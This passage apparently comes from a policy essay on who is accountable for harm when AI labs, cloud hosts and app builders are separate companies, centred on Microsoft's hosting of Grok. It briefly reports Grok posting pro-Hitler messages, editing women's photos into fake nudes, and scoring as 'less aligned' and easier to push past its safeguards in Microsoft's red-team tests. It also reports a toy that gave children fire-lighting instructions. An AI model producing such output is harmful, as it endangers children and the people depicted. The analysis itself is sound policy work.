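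| Separate builder on a lab's API, such as FoloToy on OpenAI | The builder knows its users; the lab can check requests but may not know who sent them | Either company | Both, but the lab loses little by dropping one customer | The builder; the lab if its model was defective or it helped build the app |
| Cloud company hosting another lab's model, such as Microsoft with Grok or Amazon with Claude | The builder, and the cloud company if it monitors; the lab may see very little | The builder or the cloud company; the lab only through its contracts | All three | The builder; the other two in some cases |
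| Open weights that the builder runs | The builder | The builder, or a company that rents it computers | The builder, and whoever rents it computers | The builder; the lab only in unusual cases |

A lab that both hosts the model and builds the app is the most clearly responsible for harm, but it also has the least reason to act on that responsibility. When American states wrote to xAI about Grok, the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026) described xAI as the company that owned both X and Grok. If X and xAI had still been separate companies, X could have blamed the model, and xAI could have blamed X for letting anyone edit a stranger's photograph in public.

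Even so, suing one company isn't always simple. According to Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, victims who asked Grok to remove the pictures might have to sue in a court of Musk's choosing. Someone whose photo was altered by a stranger using a startup's app normally wouldn't have agreed to any terms restricting where they could sue.

Open weights give the builder the most freedom and the least oversight. If FoloToy had run an open model on its own computers, OpenAI could not have stopped it, even if OpenAI had released the model. A builder that rents computers does have a host of sorts, and Narechania and Sitaraman note that open models still depend on a few big cloud companies. But such a host may know much less about the conversations on its computers than a company that sells access to a model.

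### Microsoft's hosting of Grok

Microsoft began offering Grok 3 on 19 May 2025, at first as a free preview, through Azure AI Foundry, the part of its cloud that provides AI models. Microsoft largely left the safeguards to the customer. In *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025), it told developers that they could "dial the safety settings up or down", with more openness for research and stricter limits for public apps.

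Microsoft was more careful with the next model, Grok 4. In July 2025 Grok posted pro-Hitler messages on X, and Musk introduced Grok 4 only days later. Warren (2025), in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, reported that Microsoft had been about to launch the model too. Instead it spent July having testers attack the model to find its weaknesses, and one of Warren's sources called some of the early test reports "very ugly". Microsoft planned a private trial for a handful of customers.

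Grok 4 reached Microsoft's customers in September, about two months after xAI released it. Microsoft now had its content filter on by default and warned that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model". In its catalogue entry, *Grok 4* (2025), Microsoft reported that its tests had found the model "less aligned" than the others it sold directly, with a higher risk of harmful output and worse results when people tried to get around its safeguards. Microsoft added that its filter might not cover every kind of harm and that customers should run their own tests before releasing an app.

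The release of Grok 4 is good evidence that a separate host can improve accountability. xAI gave the model to its own users almost immediately, while Microsoft, which had business customers to reassure, held it back and tested it. Microsoft also published an unflattering comparison that xAI had no reason to publicize.

The image scandal of January 2026 was a limited test of the arrangement, because the Grok 4 that Microsoft sold could read pictures but produce only text. Nobody could have used it to make the images that appeared on X. Microsoft isn't known to have commented publicly that month on its dealings with xAI.

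Microsoft then expanded its Grok offerings on 27 February, about six weeks after xAI blocked the most common edits. *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (Moneypenny, 2026) announced that Grok 4 was ready for general use and introduced Grok 4.1 Fast, which Microsoft's tests again found riskier than other models. This time Microsoft added a safety prompt that customers can't switch off. That is a firmer safeguard than the adjustable settings of May 2025, but a prompt is only an instruction, and Microsoft could only say it expected customers not to work around it.

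Microsoft continued to sell Grok models while publishing warnings about them. Microsoft's *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* repeats the finding about Grok 4.1, and its *Grok 4.3* calls Grok 4.3 "less safe" than other models Microsoft sells directly. Argon Systems' *Grok 4.6 comes to Microsoft Foundry Models* reports that Microsoft added another version in August 2026. Microsoft charges for the text that customers send to Grok and receive from it, so it earns more when they use Grok more. Publishing a warning lets Microsoft keep that income and, if an app later causes harm, respond that it had warned the app's builder.

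A host can police the apps that run on its computers, but it has no direct control over what a lab does elsewhere. Microsoft's precautions protected only people who used Grok through Microsoft, not the women whose photographs people altered on X. Microsoft did have some influence over xAI, since its cloud is, by Warren's account, an important way for xAI to reach business customers. It could have threatened to stop selling Grok until xAI fixed the image editor, but there is no sign that it did.

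### How a contract can move the responsibility

Microsoft also uses other labs' models in its own products, where the contract matters more than the number of companies involved. In February 2026 it added Grok, run by xAI, to Copilot Studio, a tool businesses use to build AI agents. Microsoft's *xAI Grok 4.1 Fast now available in Copilot Studio for US customers* (2026) warned administrators that their data would leave the area Microsoft audits and that xAI's terms would apply instead of Microsoft's. The option was off until an administrator turned it on.

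An employee using such an agent would see a tool built with a Microsoft product, but xAI would run the model, under terms the employee had probably never read. If something went wrong, the employer might have to take it up with xAI.

Microsoft had once offered Claude on similar terms. Businesses that used it in a research tool accepted Anthropic's contract, and Microsoft told them that its own audit requirements and its promise to cover copyright claims didn't apply. It later made Anthropic a subprocessor, meaning a supplier that works under Microsoft's supervision. Microsoft's own terms then covered Claude, so customers could hold Microsoft to its usual commitments, including the copyright promise in products that have one.

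Grok followed in September 2026. Windows Central's *Grok is now in Microsoft Copilot* reports that some customers could try it in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, where it ran as a subprocessor under Microsoft's own system prompts. The trial excluded the European Union and the United Kingdom. Within seven months, Microsoft had gone from giving notice that xAI's terms applied to including Grok in its own product, so a company evidently can accept responsibility for a model it didn't train when it has enough commercial incentive.

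### Amazon's hosting of Claude

Amazon's interests are more complicated than Microsoft's were with Grok. Amazon runs Claude for its cloud customers, sells its own competing Nova models, and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. When a customer uses Claude, Amazon gains from both the cloud bill and the value of its stake. It would therefore have two reasons to overlook misuse, although a scandal could also damage its investment.

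Authority over the customer is also split. Anthropic's usage policy covers people who use Claude through a cloud provider. When that provider is Amazon, Amazon runs the service that handles their requests, so Anthropic's rules are of limited use unless Amazon enforces them or tells Anthropic what it has seen.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft got early access to Claude Mythos Preview even though they compete with Anthropic. All three have also invested in the company, according to Ramzanali and Rajan. Under Ramzanali and Rajan's draft law, a small security company that was left out could complain that Anthropic unfairly favored its investors. Anthropic would then have to defend its choice to someone outside the company. It would have a strong defense, because much of the world relies on those three companies' software and flaws in a small firm's software endanger fewer people.

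### What separation gains and what it splits

The best argument for separating the model host from the app builder is that the host can punish the builder without hurting itself much, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. A separate host may also test a model or app that its maker was in a hurry to release, as Microsoft did.

A host has to know about a problem before it can punish anyone, and OpenAI learned about Kumma from a consumer group. A host that didn't build the app is freer to punish the developer, but it doesn't have better information about misuse. It also doesn't always have a motive to act, since most customers who quietly misuse a model still pay for it.

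Some safeguards need information that separate companies hold. To warn a parent that a fifteen-year-old is planning suicide, someone must recognise the danger in the messages, know the user's age and have the parent's address. OpenAI can do all of this in ChatGPT, but for the homework app, each company has only some of the information. Neither will send a warning unless they have agreed in advance what each will tell the other.

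A lab could let builders mark a request as coming from a minor, and could return a signal when its systems detected a possible emergency. The builder would have to name someone to receive that signal. Marking requests would give the lab more information about children, which some parents wouldn't want, but a mark showing only that a user is under 18 reveals much less than a name or a birthday.

Separate companies can also blame each other. In the Garcia case, Google argued that it did not design or manage Character.AI. The Center for American Progress said a system in which only one party can be liable is unacceptable, and that seems right when the host and the builder are separate companies. If only the builder is liable, the host can ignore a problem, and if only the host is liable, the builder has less reason to fix its app.

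A lab that both hosts the model and builds the app avoids these problems only if it uses what it knows. OpenAI does both, yet it failed to do so in Common Sense Media's test of warnings to parents. Separating ChatGPT from OpenAI would make such warnings harder to send.

Separating ownership therefore looks like a better remedy for unfair competition than for unsafe apps. An outside audit of whether the alerts work, with penalties if they don't, would do more to protect the fifteen-year-old than a new owner for ChatGPT would.

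### Evidence from telephones, banks and app stores

The strongest evidence for neutrality comes from telephone and internet rules. Narechania and Sitaraman say that rules on separation and non-discrimination helped internet applications grow, because the companies that owned the lines couldn't keep the new businesses for themselves. This evidence applies fairly well to a lab's prices, speed and usage limits.

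Telephone-style neutrality applies poorly to safety. A telephone company carries a conversation but doesn't take part in it, so it can treat all callers alike regardless of what they say. A model host's computers write half of the conversation. If the host had to ignore the content, it couldn't catch a toy that gives children instructions for lighting fires. A neutrality rule for models therefore needs a wider safety exception than one for telephone lines, which gives the host more room to disguise an attack on a rival as a safety measure.

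American banks have long faced limits on owning ordinary commercial businesses and on forcing customers to buy one product to get another. Many financial apps now depend on a bank much as a startup depends on an AI lab. The app deals with the customer and the bank holds the money. Synapse, a company that connected such apps to banks, went bankrupt in 2024, and its records of who owned what didn't match the money the banks held. A court-appointed trustee estimated that $65 million to $96 million was missing. Many people couldn't get at their savings for months while the companies disputed who was responsible.

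The banks were regulated and had separate owners from the apps, but this didn't protect customers when no company had a complete record. Harm from a chatbot would be even harder to trace, because a dangerous conversation doesn't show up in the accounts the way a missing deposit does.

App stores are the closest comparison to a model host, since Apple and Google can remove apps they didn't build. Both kept X and Grok in their stores despite the three senators' request to remove them (Fortune, 2026). Google sells a rival chatbot and might have gained users from Grok's removal, but removing a competitor would have invited the same complaint that labs face when they refuse to serve one. A host may therefore be slow to act against a powerful app, whether or not the two compete, and removing X would have been much harder than removing FoloToy was.

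Penalties can give a host a financial reason to check what outside developers are doing. Facebook paid a fine of nearly $5 billion, which the Center for American Progress attributes partly to Facebook's failure to secure its users' data and to abuse of the platform by apps Facebook hadn't built. The fine came only after the abuse, but it gave other platforms such a reason. No AI lab is known to have faced a comparable penalty for a customer's app.
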